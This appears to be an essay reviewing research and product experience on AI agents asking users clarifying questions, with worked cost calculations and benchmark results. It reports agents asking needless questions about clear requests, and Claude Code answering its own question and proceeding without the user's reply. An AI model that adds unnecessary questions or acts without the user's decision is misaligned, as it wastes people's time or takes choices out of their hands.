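An agent can ask its questions in ordinary text, but the Claude Code team found that answering them took too long. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), also by Shihipar, describes three attempts to improve on this. The team first added a list of questions to the tool the model uses to submit a plan. This confused the model, since the answers might contradict the plan. The team then asked the model to write its questions in a text format that the harness could turn into buttons, but the model added sentences, dropped options or abandoned the format.

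The third attempt was a separate tool called AskUserQuestion, which the model can call at any point. The harness then shows the user a dialog with several possible answers and pauses the agent until the user responds.

In his talk, Shihipar described how the use of this tool changed as the models improved. Opus 4 could barely call it, and he had to adjust the tool to make it work. Around the time of Opus 4.5, he tried asking for 40 questions about a specification and found that the model could interview him. With Opus 4.8 and Fable, the agent can build a web page that reports on the problem and includes the questions. He gave no measurements, so it is unclear how many of the 40 questions were worth answering.

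A web page can put a sketch or a comparison next to a question, which should help when the answer is a matter of taste. But it presents all the questions at once, so the agent can't base each question on the previous answer.

Users can answer faster when the agent offers options, but they may not understand what they are choosing. A parent who has never been to Lisbon can pick Alfama from a list of three districts without realising how steep it is. The agent should explain what each option would mean for this family, and the user should feel free to reject all of them.

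*Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, Claude Code three times answered its own question and went ahead while the writer was still thinking. He then discovered that it now did this whenever a user had not replied within 60 seconds. In an online discussion, Shihipar, who introduced himself as Thariq from the Claude Code team, apologised and said he had made the change because questions were unexpectedly holding up long jobs. Another user confirmed this, saying he had left the agent to work for hours and come back to find it waiting for an answer to an early question.

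Anthropic has since made the dialogs wait by default and turned the timeout into an option. Shihipar also said he had not really intended the tool as a safety gate, although some users treated it as one. Anyone who needs to approve dangerous actions is therefore better off controlling them through the agent's permissions than relying on the agent to ask.

### What an answer is worth

Both sides in that dispute had a point, because a question costs time and so does a wrong guess. The *value of information* is how much better the expected outcome becomes if the user answers a question before the agent acts. Let *r* stand for the possible readings of a request and *p(r)* for their probabilities. Let *C(a, r)* be the cost, in minutes, if the agent builds *a* when the user meant *r*. Then the value of learning the right reading is

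V = min_a Σ_r p(r) C(a, r) − Σ_r p(r) min_a C(a, r)

The first term is the expected cost of the agent's best guess without asking. The second is the expected cost if the agent first learns which reading is right and builds accordingly. Asking is worthwhile if *V* is greater than the cost of the question.

Suppose the developer requests an invoice export for the accounts team. The agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to the team wanting a file to download and 0.3 to it wanting a shared spreadsheet that updates itself. Building the wrong one would waste 240 minutes, and answering a question would take the developer 3 minutes. If the agent doesn't ask, it should build the download, which wastes an expected 0.3 × 240 = 72 minutes. A correct answer would reduce that waste to zero, so asking saves an expected 72 − 3 = 69 minutes.

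Now suppose the agent has a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether to list the newest invoices first or last, and reversing the order later would take only 4 minutes. Guessing would lead to an average of 0.5 × 4 = 2 minutes of rework, so a 3-minute question would waste 1 minute on average. An agent that asked about its most uncertain choices first would start with this question. It therefore helps to tell the agent to prioritise questions whose answers would change the design, not just to ask about "anything ambiguous".

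Users don't always know the answer. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the developer cannot say what accounts want, and the agent then uses its best guess, the first question saves an average of 0.6 × 72 − 3 = 40.2 minutes.

*The value of three invented questions, each of which takes 3 minutes*

| Question | Chance that the best guess is wrong | Cost of a wrong guess (minutes) | Chance that the user can answer | Net saving (minutes) |
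|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download or shared spreadsheet? | 0.3 | 240 | 1.0 | 69 |
| Newest invoices first or last? | 0.5 | 4 | 1.0 | −1 |
| Download or shared spreadsheet, if the developer may not know | 0.3 | 240 | 0.6 | 40.2 |

The probabilities are the weakest part of this calculation, because the agent has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. But the estimate often doesn't need to be precise. If a wrong guess would waste 240 minutes and the user knows the answer, a 3-minute question saves time on average whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 3 ÷ 240, or 1.25 per cent. An agent that is 95 per cent sure should still ask, because its 5 per cent chance of being wrong is above that threshold.

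Whether the agent should wait for an answer also depends on how soon the user can reply. If the developer has gone out and replies 90 minutes later, waiting delays the work by 90 minutes to avoid an expected delay of 72. In that case the agent would do better to start on its best guess, or on parts of the job that don't depend on the answer. Waiting would be better than guessing if a wrong guess could delete the invoices, because that would do far more harm than a 240-minute delay. An interview avoids most of this waiting because the agent asks its questions while the user is still there.

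Ten questions that each look worthwhile at the start may together save much less than the sum of their separate values, because the answer to one can make another less useful. For example, if the developer mentions that the accounts department checks the total once a month, a download becomes much more likely, and asking about it directly is worth less.

### Possibilities that nobody has listed

The formula adds up losses over a list of readings that somebody has to write. If neither the developer nor the agent has thought of the leak that made colleagues withdraw the earlier export, that danger is missing from the list rather than given a low probability, so it adds nothing to the value of any question. Adding an entry called "something else" with a probability of 5 per cent wouldn't help much, because nobody could say how large the loss would be or which question would settle it.

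However, the list may belong to the agent. An agent that knows the passport rule can work out that it is worth asking about, so an interview can reach some of the user's unknown unknowns. The agent cannot estimate the value of a question about something that neither side has considered.

Economists have found that this kind of ignorance is surprisingly hard even to describe. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, examined the model of knowledge that economists normally use. It starts with a set *S* of all possible states of the world. An event *E*, such as "the border officials will refuse one of the passports", is the set of states in which it is true. *K(E)* is the set of states in which the person knows *E*, and *U(E)* is the set in which they are unaware of it. The symbol ¬ means "not". Four conditions seem reasonable:

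- *Plausibility:* a person who is unaware of *E* does not know *E*, and does not know that they don't know it. So U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)).
- *KU introspection:* a person never knows that they are unaware of a particular *E*. So K(U(E)) = ∅.
- *AU reflection:* a person who is unaware of *E* is also unaware of being unaware of it. So U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
- *Necessitation:* a person knows anything that is true in every state. So K(S) = S.

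Together they lead to an absurd result:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅

If the parent is unaware of *E*, then by AU reflection they are also unaware of *U(E)*, and by plausibility they don't know that they don't know *U(E)*. But by KU introspection, the parent doesn't know *U(E)* in any state. The statement "the parent doesn't know *U(E)*" is therefore true in every state, so by necessitation the parent does know that they don't know *U(E)*. This contradiction can be avoided only if *U(E)* is empty, which means that nobody in the model is ever unaware of anything.

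*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes that this rules out the standard model, arguing that Dekel and colleagues do not establish their claim. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models can represent two of them but may not be adequate for the third.

The calculation for the invoice export has the same limitation whoever is right, because it uses only the readings on the list. One remedy is to lengthen the list before ranking the questions, which is a reason to do a blind spot pass before the interview. It also makes sense to keep some time and money in reserve. KU introspection rules out only knowing which particular matter one is unaware of, so people can still expect, from experience, that there will be one.

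### Questions that people can answer

To decide what to ask, an agent has to guess how much an answer would help and whether the user has it. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) measured both for software repairs, using 500 reports of real problems in open-source programs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 identified which of six kinds of information each report contained, then rewrote the report without some of them. The six kinds were the error, the expected behaviour, details of how to make the repair, outside references, the steps to reproduce the problem, and the software versions involved.

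An agent built on Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, then tried to make the repairs. A repair counted as successful only if the program passed all its tests afterwards. Across 700 shortened reports, the success rate fell from 43.8 per cent with the full information to 23.7 per cent without it.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared how much each kind of information mattered using Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides credit for a result among several contributors. It averages how much each one adds to every possible combination of the others. Information about the error scored highest at 0.183, followed by details of how to make the repair at 0.098 and a description of the expected behaviour at 0.057. The margins of error overlapped, so the order is tentative, but it makes sense for repairs, because an error message often points to the faulty file and a description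 of correct behaviour doesn't. When the task is to build a new dashboard or plan a holiday, there is no error message, and the user's purpose probably matters more.

The researchers next had GPT-5 and a smaller version, GPT-5 nano, write questions about 500 of the shortened reports. They counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer but the shortened one didn't. Four traits were slightly more common in answerable questions than in the others.

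*Traits of answerable questions, with examples from Vijayvargiya and colleagues*

| Trait | Example of an answerable question | Example of an unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for evidence the user can share | "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it failed) | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
| Asks for a precise value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
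| Asks for something small | "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" | "Describe your entire architecture" |
| Asks for something the user can do or observe | Run the tests and share the output | "What would happen if you refactored?" |

The same approach works outside programming. The parent doesn't know which district of Lisbon is best for the family, but can say how far the grandmother walks and what time the children go to bed. Users who can't answer a question can ask the agent what they would need to look at to answer it.

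Success levelled off as the number of questions rose, while the share of answerable ones fell. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that irrelevant or unusable material in the context cancels out the information gained from extra questions. The pattern is only a correlation, and a confusing report might both prompt more questions and be harder to fix. Still, later questions are probably less useful than earlier ones, especially when an agent asks the best ones first.

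### Three questions instead of five

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model with eight billion parameters that only asks questions. They rewarded four qualities equally in each set of questions: not asking for facts already in the report, avoiding stock questions that would fit any report, asking for things the user could supply, and concentrating on the kinds of information that had mattered most. They then compared CLARITI with the two GPT-5 models on 250 shortened reports, using the same agent to make the repairs each time.

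*Results on 250 shortened reports. The last column is the share of questions whose answers appeared only in the original report.*

| Source of the questions | Successful repairs (%) | Questions per report | Answerable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4 | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 | 33.9 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 | 36.9 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 | 37.3 |
| No questions, but the full report | 41.6 | – | – |

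CLARITI made three more successful repairs than GPT-5 out of 250, so the two did about equally well, but CLARITI asked fewer questions, averaging 3.0 against GPT-5's 5.1. Its questions recovered three quarters of the success lost to the missing information, even though fewer than two in five were answerable, which is roughly one usable answer per report.

One report concerned unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduced the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5's questions included whether the spaces were explicit or came from "TeX glue", the stretchable spacing that the typesetting program inserts. Few people who notice an odd gap in a PDF would know the answer. For another report, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, GPT-5 nano asked only for facts it already had, and CLARITI asked nothing.

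When the researchers trained the model without the reward for answerability, success dropped to 24.4 per cent. They conclude that unanswerable questions do active harm by cluttering the context. Their figures don't quite support this, because 24.4 per cent is slightly better than asking nothing. GPT-5 nano's questions were also no more answerable than those of the weakened model (33.9 and 34.1 per cent), yet they led to 29.6 per cent success. Something besides the share of unanswerable questions must have affected success.

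GPT-5 played the user in these tests and had access to the original report. A real person might know less than the report contains, or might find out more by running a command. Simulated users can also behave differently from people. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) found such differences between a simulated user and 30 human participants. The models also had to ask all their questions in a single round, so the experiment cannot show whether it is better to ask one at a time.

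### Interviews compared with written requests

The best evidence from people comes from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), which compared being interviewed by GPT-4 with writing down one's preferences. The paper calls the interview method GATE (generative active task elicitation). Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like.

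Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Others answered GPT-4's questions for five minutes, and the researchers varied the type of question:

- *Examples to judge*, such as whether the participant would like to read an invented article about yoga and mental health
- *Yes-or-no questions*, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"
- *Open-ended questions*, such as which hobbies the participant enjoys and why

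For articles only, two more groups labelled existing news stories, as people do to train a conventional recommendation system. Everybody then judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 predicted these judgements from the paragraph or the interview record, and scored higher when it gave more probability to the answer the person chose.

Interviews led to better predictions than written paragraphs in 6 of the 10 settings that Li and colleagues count, and in 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on every subject, though the difference on the ethics of stealing bread could have been chance. This is mildly encouraging for tools that offer a choice of answers, since people can answer closed questions quickly and the answers still gave GPT-4 a good deal of information. Open-ended questions worked particularly well for articles, where people's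 interests range widely and yes-or-no questions would take a long time to cover them.

Participants generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so. Examples and yes-or-no questions were the least demanding. Participants also said the questions raised aspects they had not considered. This happened more with email addresses and stolen bread than with articles, probably because the first two subjects have more awkward cases. These reports are direct evidence, though self-reported, that an interview can uncover unknown unknowns.

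The written paragraphs show why people need help. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information at all, although Li and colleagues say this may be noise. People also overestimated how well their paragraphs covered their preferences. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their coverage of their preferences about articles at 5.3 before they saw the new cases and 3.9 afterwards. For their views on stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

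An interviewer might also change people's minds, which would make its predictions look better than they were. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the judgements of people who had been interviewed with those of people who had written a paragraph, and found no such effect. However, the check would reveal only a change in the average judgement, which could stay the same if some participants became stricter and others more lenient.

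Predicting whether somebody would read an article is much simpler than planning a holiday or building an export. Each group had only about 20 to 30 people, all English speakers in the United States, and participants could not ask GPT-4 what a question meant. The written paragraph was also a weaker comparison than a careful request that follows a checklist. Newer models should be better at asking questions, but they can also infer more from a short paragraph, so the interview's advantage may have grown or shrunk since 2023.

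Nobody seems to have published a direct repetition of the experiment with people and current models. The nearest recent work, *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), tested Ditto, a system that questions people about the interface they want while it generates one. The paper's first study suggested that reactions to being questioned varied more between people than between tasks, and that participants began to form preferences about how they wanted the system to ask. Three of them then used Ditto for their own work over three days, in at least six sessions each, and afterwards saw a profile of how they seemed to like being questioned.

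Three people are far too few to show which style of interview works best. But if the difference between people is real, a user who notices that they answer multiple-choice questions carelessly, or lose patience after the sixth question, would benefit from saying so in their standing instructions, which apply to every later interview.

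## How well agents ask, and how people answer

To interview a user well, an agent has to notice that something is missing, ask about the part that matters, and use the answer. An agent building the developer's invoice export could fail at any of these. It might not notice that "this year" is ambiguous, notice a gap but ask about the font, or learn that the financial year starts in April and still select invoices from January.

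*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests the three abilities separately, because a single success rate can't show which one failed. It introduces an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, the collection of software faults later used to test CLARITI. On these incomplete reports, interaction with a user improved performance by up to 74 per cent over runs without it. This seems to be a relative gain, which would raise a success rate of 20 per cent to about 35 per cent. It shows how much answers can help, but not how reliably agents notice that they need them.

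### What agents gain from being able to ask

Huang and colleagues could only estimate what answers would have added, because nobody replied to their agents. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a tool for asking questions and a simulated user to answer them. The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests whether agents can choose and use external tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to large programs.

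A language model first split each request into pieces of information. It scored each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (how badly the task would go wrong without it) and for guessability (how easily an agent could work it out), which gave a priority for removal:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file scores 1, because a wrong name fails the task and nobody could guess the right one. An essential input file that the agent could find by listing a folder scores 0.5.

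The researchers then deleted one or two pieces from each request. One original request required the agent to calculate each employee's earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The shortened version omits the calculation but still requires a column headed "Total Earnings", so a capable agent might guess the rest. They ran the shortened requests several times to find out how serious each gap was. They called a gap outcome-critical if the agent always failed, divergent if results varied, and benign if it always succeeded. They discarded requests that had turned into a different but complete task, as when "users aged 18 to 34" becomes "all users". The final benchmark has 285 requests.

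*Percentage of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, for two of the five models. The last column gives the share of runs in which the agent asked something.*

| Benchmark | Model | Full request | Shortened, no questions | Shortened, with questions | Runs with a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
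| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 61.5 | 33.8 | 40.3 | 87 |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 29.4 | 35.3 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11 |

Being able to ask helped in five of these six cases. In the sixth, Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever used the tool. The gains were small on TheAgentCompany, perhaps because one recovered detail doesn't help much in a long task that agents often fail anyway. The 100 per cent for GPT-5.2 is partly due to selection, since the researchers kept only MCP-Atlas tasks it had solved at least once. It might have scored lower on another attempt with the full request.

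On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking questions, but Sonnet 4.5 gained more than twice as much per question. A language model that reviewed the questions flagged unnecessary clarification in 38 per cent of the runs where GPT-5.2 asked anything, compared with 22 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Questions helped most where the gap was outcome-critical, and in those cases Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 14 to 70 per cent. Where the gap was benign, GPT-5.2 did worse with questions, but by only two tasks out of 20.

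### Measuring how much a missing fact matters

Repeated trials can show that an agent fails without a detail, but only roughly how much the detail is worth. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, calculate that value with a solver, a program that finds the best possible plan. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, rostering nurses and scheduling aircraft landings.

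In each task, the agent receives a short request and incomplete records. An *operator*, played by a person or a language model, has a few facts about the day that the records omit or get wrong. Some are standing rules that nobody wrote down, and others are recent events, such as a truck breaking down that morning. A few are corrections, for example to a record that still lists a care worker for nursing checks after her certificate has lapsed. The agent can question the operator and use a solver before it submits a plan. It is told to ask before planning because its first plan will count. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

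In the paper's main example, the agent must plan a morning of door-to-door rides so that two vehicles drive the shortest total distance. In the records, vehicle 1's return deadline is 11:40, but the operator knows that today the deadline is 10:00.

To score a plan, the benchmark assigns it a loss. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is the fraction by which it costs more than the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. The importance of a hidden fact *h* is its *regret*, the loss that even the safest plan risks if the agent doesn't know whether *h* is true:

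Δ_h = min_x max{ℓ(x; without h), ℓ(x; with h)}

Here *x* is a plan and ℓ is its loss. The formula gives the plan for which the worse of the two results is least bad.

Suppose the best plan according to the records covers 100 kilometres, but the best plan if vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 covers 135.3 kilometres. (The distances are invented, but the proportion comes from the paper.) An agent that hasn't asked could choose the shorter plan, but if the early deadline holds, that plan is impossible and its loss is 1. The longer plan works either way and at worst covers 35.3 per cent more distance than necessary, so it is the safer choice, and the regret is 0.353.

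*Regret for four of the operator's facts in the ride-planning task*

| Hidden fact | If the agent knows only the records | If it also knows all the other hidden facts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |
| A passenger called Peter has a companion | 0 | 0 |

Vehicle 2's deadline sounds as important as vehicle 1's, but the best plan is the same with or without it. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a *twin*. An agent that asks about everything will learn both deadlines, but one that works out what could change its plan should ask about vehicle 1's.

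The two columns differ because the importance of a fact depends on what else the agent knows. Vehicle 1's deadline hardly matters once the agent knows the rest, presumably because the other facts already force a route that brings the vehicle back early. The 25-minute limit makes no difference to the best plan based on the records, but it adds 14.1 per cent to the distance once the other facts have changed that plan. An answer can therefore raise or lower the value of a later question, which is another reason for an agent to choose its questions one at a time.

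A fact can also lower the best possible result without being worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup reduces the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the fact has a regret of zero when the agent knows the other facts. The true price of maltose changes the best blend and has a regret of 0.093.

Unlike the value of information, regret can be calculated without estimating probabilities. But a very unlikely fact can have as much regret as a likely one, so a user with limited time would still want to know which facts are plausible.

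### Whether agents ask about the facts that matter

Tang and colleagues tested four models on all 43 tasks, using a simulated operator that imitated how people had answered in an earlier part of the study. They also tested each model with all the hidden facts provided at the start, to measure how well it could plan when nothing was missing.

*Results on the 43 tasks. The last two columns show what the agents learned before submitting their first plan.*

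| Model | Questions per task | Loss when told everything | Loss of first plan when it must ask | Loss of final plan | Relevant facts learned (%) | Twins learned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 52 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 39 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 43 | 38 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 3 | 0 |

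GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had every fact, but its loss rose to 0.60 when it had to ask. Almost all of that loss came from the 58 per cent of tasks in which its first plan was impossible to carry out, each of which counts as a loss of 1. Nearly all the remaining plans were close to the best.

The three models that asked regularly learned 39 to 52 per cent of the relevant facts and 32 to 41 per cent of the twins. An agent that asked without regard to its plan would learn both at about the same rate, so these models showed only a slight preference for the relevant facts, and the margins of error for the two rates overlap for each model. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, although it was given the same instruction to ask before planning.

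Learning half the relevant facts is often not enough, because one missing fact can make a plan impossible. If an agent has an independent 52 per cent chance of learning each of two vital facts, it will learn both only 27 per cent of the time.

GPT-6.1 Sol's preference for relevant facts over twins disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks, where it asked an average of 11.2 questions and learned 37 per cent of the relevant facts and 39 per cent of the twins. It asked an average of only 3.3 questions on the eight easiest tasks, yet its first plans there had a loss of 0.18, so the number of questions reflected the size of the task more than how well the model asked.

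The rules of the benchmark partly explain the poor results. The simulated operator answered only questions about specific objects, so an agent couldn't collect every fact by asking "any other constraints?" If a question covered more than three objects, the operator asked for a narrower one. With at most 15 messages from the operator, an agent could check no more than 45 objects. In an interview, a dispatcher might answer a broad question with three facts at once, so the benchmark may understate what agents would learn. But a dispatcher may also forget vehicle 1's deadline until somebody asks about it, just as the art historian didn't mention his paper photographs until the analyst asked about file types.

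The agents could have chosen better questions by using the solver to try an earlier return time for each vehicle, then asking only about the vehicle whose deadline changed the route. Tang and colleagues suggest ranking questions in a similar way but didn't test it.

Every model improved after the operator rejected a plan. GLM-5.3 Flash's loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 even though it hardly asked anything, and the other three ended with almost the same loss as each other. Someone who sees only the final plans can't tell which agents asked well. This may not matter if the rejected plan was only a draft, but a fact that comes out after the vehicles have left is much less useful.

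### How people answer

In the human part of the study, 19 participants played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, not including the ride-planning task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was always the planning agent. Because the participants were not experts in scheduling or logistics, the researchers gave them the hidden facts in writing. Participants could also see whether a plan would work, and a helper program could point out which fact a question was about.

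Half of the participants' 321 replies had 15 characters or fewer, not counting spaces, and four in ten had no punctuation. Their replies still contained an average of 1.36 hidden facts, compared with 1.24 in the longer replies of an ordinary simulated operator.

People and the ordinary simulated operator differed most clearly in how they replied to a wrong plan. In 43 per cent of their replies, people rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. The simulated operator omitted the fact in only 7 per cent. Someone who writes "no, that won't work" has told the agent that it is missing something, but the agent still has to find out what.

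The 43 per cent is not a good estimate of how often this happens at work. Participants had agreed to answer only specific questions, and some may have thought this rule also applied when they rejected a plan, though the simulated operator had the same rule and nearly always gave the fact. A real dispatcher has more reason to explain, because the vehicles have to run. But the dispatcher has no written list of relevant facts or program to check the plan, and so might not notice the fault.

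*Percentage of plans that nobody could have carried out, on the same 22 tasks*

| Operator | What the agent knew at the start | First plan | Final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Request and records | 32.9 | 7.6 |
| Ordinary simulated operator | Request and records | 48.5 | 6.1 |
| People | All the hidden facts as well | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary simulated operator | All the hidden facts as well | 3.0 | 0.0 |

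When people answered the agent's questions, its first plans failed less often than with the simulated operator, but its final plans failed slightly more often. Giving the agent the facts at the start made a much larger difference than changing who answered.

Tang and colleagues used the sessions to build CalOp, the simulated operator in the four-model comparison. It copies how often people accept, reject or correct a plan, how long their replies are, and how many facts they give at once. After a wrong plan, it withheld the correcting fact 48 per cent of the time. Across 11 measures of its replies, CalOp was about twice as close to people as the ordinary simulator, though still imperfect. It failed one check because it mentioned a football match but not that somebody couldn't attend.

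CalOp's more realistic replies did not consistently make planning harder. In a test with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 24 tasks, the first plan was impossible on 16 tasks with CalOp and 14 with the ordinary simulator. But the final plan was the best possible on 20 tasks with CalOp and 17 with the ordinary simulator. Each task was run only once with each simulator, so these differences could easily be chance.

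### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated users supplied the answers in LHAW and in the tests of CLARITI, so it matters how well they represent people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles customers' requests. The simulated users varied less from one another than the people did and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. Language models that rated the agents often gave higher marks than people did.

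A user this obliging could hide a weakness in any of the three abilities. If the user volunteers a detail, the agent doesn't have to notice that it was missing. If the user answers a vague question with exactly the right fact, the agent doesn't have to ask about what matters. If the user doesn't object to a misunderstanding, the test may not show whether the agent can respond to an objection.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on difficult tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The study used τ-bench's retail tasks and had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and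 Indian English, so a good average result may hide how an agent performs for some of its users.

Comparing success rates from experiments with different simulated users is therefore risky. Comparing two agents that face the same cooperative simulated user is fairer, though the one that scores higher may only be better at handling that user. LHAW's gains have a further limitation, because its simulated user had the original request and always knew the missing detail.

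### What training changes

Language models learn mainly to answer questions and get little training in when to ask them. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) tried to teach this with CIGAsk, a method that rewards a model separately for deciding when to ask and for what it asks.

In one example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. A model prompted to clarify asks for more context. The user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong figure. The model trained with CIGAsk asks which period the user means. The user says 2019, and the model gives the right answer.

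The first reward measures how much the user's reply helps to predict the correct answer *y*:

gain = log P(y | conversation with the reply) − log P(y | conversation without the reply)

If the reply to a question raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. If the reply only repeats the request, the probability stays about the same and the gain is close to zero. The probabilities are calculated with a copy of the model that training does not change, so that the standard for a good question doesn't shift as the model learns.

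The second reward adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous request and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about one or asks about a clear one. The model gets no bonus for answering a clear request immediately.

*Results for a model with seven billion parameters on questions about financial reports. Accuracy measures the overlap in words with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.*

| Rewards used, besides one for correct answers | Accuracy | Accuracy after asking | Asked when ambiguous (%) | Asked when clear (%) |
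|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3 | 26.0 |
| Only what to ask | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
| Only when to ask | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7 | 3.5 |

The model missed most of the ambiguous requests when it was trained without the reward for when to ask. Without the reward for what to ask, it still noticed most of them, but its questions helped less. This is evidence that knowing when to ask and knowing what to ask are separate abilities, at least in a small model.

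The trained model still asked too much. It asked for clarification on 87.3 per cent of the ambiguous requests and 26 per cent of the clear ones. Only about 16 per cent of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so if the test had the same mix, about six in ten of the model's questions were about clear requests. People who usually write clear requests might find such a model tiresome.

Prompting the same base model worked badly. When it could choose between asking and answering, it asked a clarifying question on about 33 per cent of ambiguous requests and 41 per cent of clear ones. When a prompt required it to ask every time, its accuracy was 0.177, compared with 0.312 when it always answered directly. These results come from a small model answering questions with a cooperative simulated user, so they are weak evidence of how a current large agent responds to a prompt.

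In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a similar reward with agents that use tools. They trained a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters to monitor an agent working on τ-bench tasks and step in with a question when the agent seemed to lack information. During training, the simulated user gave details only in response to specific, relevant questions, so the model was not rewarded for vague ones.

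Across five agents, average success was 23.6 per cent without the extra model and 27.3 per cent with it, and the model asked 1.2 questions per task. With an untrained model of eight billion parameters, which asked 2.6 questions per task, success was 23.0 per cent. Training therefore brought better results with fewer questions, even though the trained model was much smaller.

The researchers also tried rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good, but such questions can fail to get the information the agent needs. With one of the agents, Qwen3-8B, this method reduced average success to 13.2 per cent, from 15.4 per cent with no questions.

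The same agent succeeded on only 18.0 per cent of tasks when given a complete statement of the user's wishes, and on 17.8 per cent with the trained questioner. The questions therefore recovered almost all the success lost to missing information, but the agent still failed more than four tasks in five. Better questions could do little to reduce those failures, because the agent failed almost as often when it had all the facts.

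### Prompting an agent to ask

Users can tell an agent when they welcome questions, even though they can't retrain it. Pu and colleagues tested this approach by adding a note about the user's availability to the instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Effect of the note on 300 runs of MCP-Atlas tasks. Progress is the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent passed.*

| What the note said about the user | Questions asked | Gain in progress from asking (points) |
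|---|---|---|
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| Waiting in a live session, so do not guess | 266 | 25.6 |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Very busy, so interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

Encouraging questions produced 80 more of them and added 2.3 points, while discouraging them produced 62 fewer and subtracted 6.6 points. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 was already asking most of the useful questions, and that discouraging questions is a bigger risk than failing to encourage them. But a model that rarely asks, as Sonnet 4.5 did on software repairs, might respond more strongly to encouragement.

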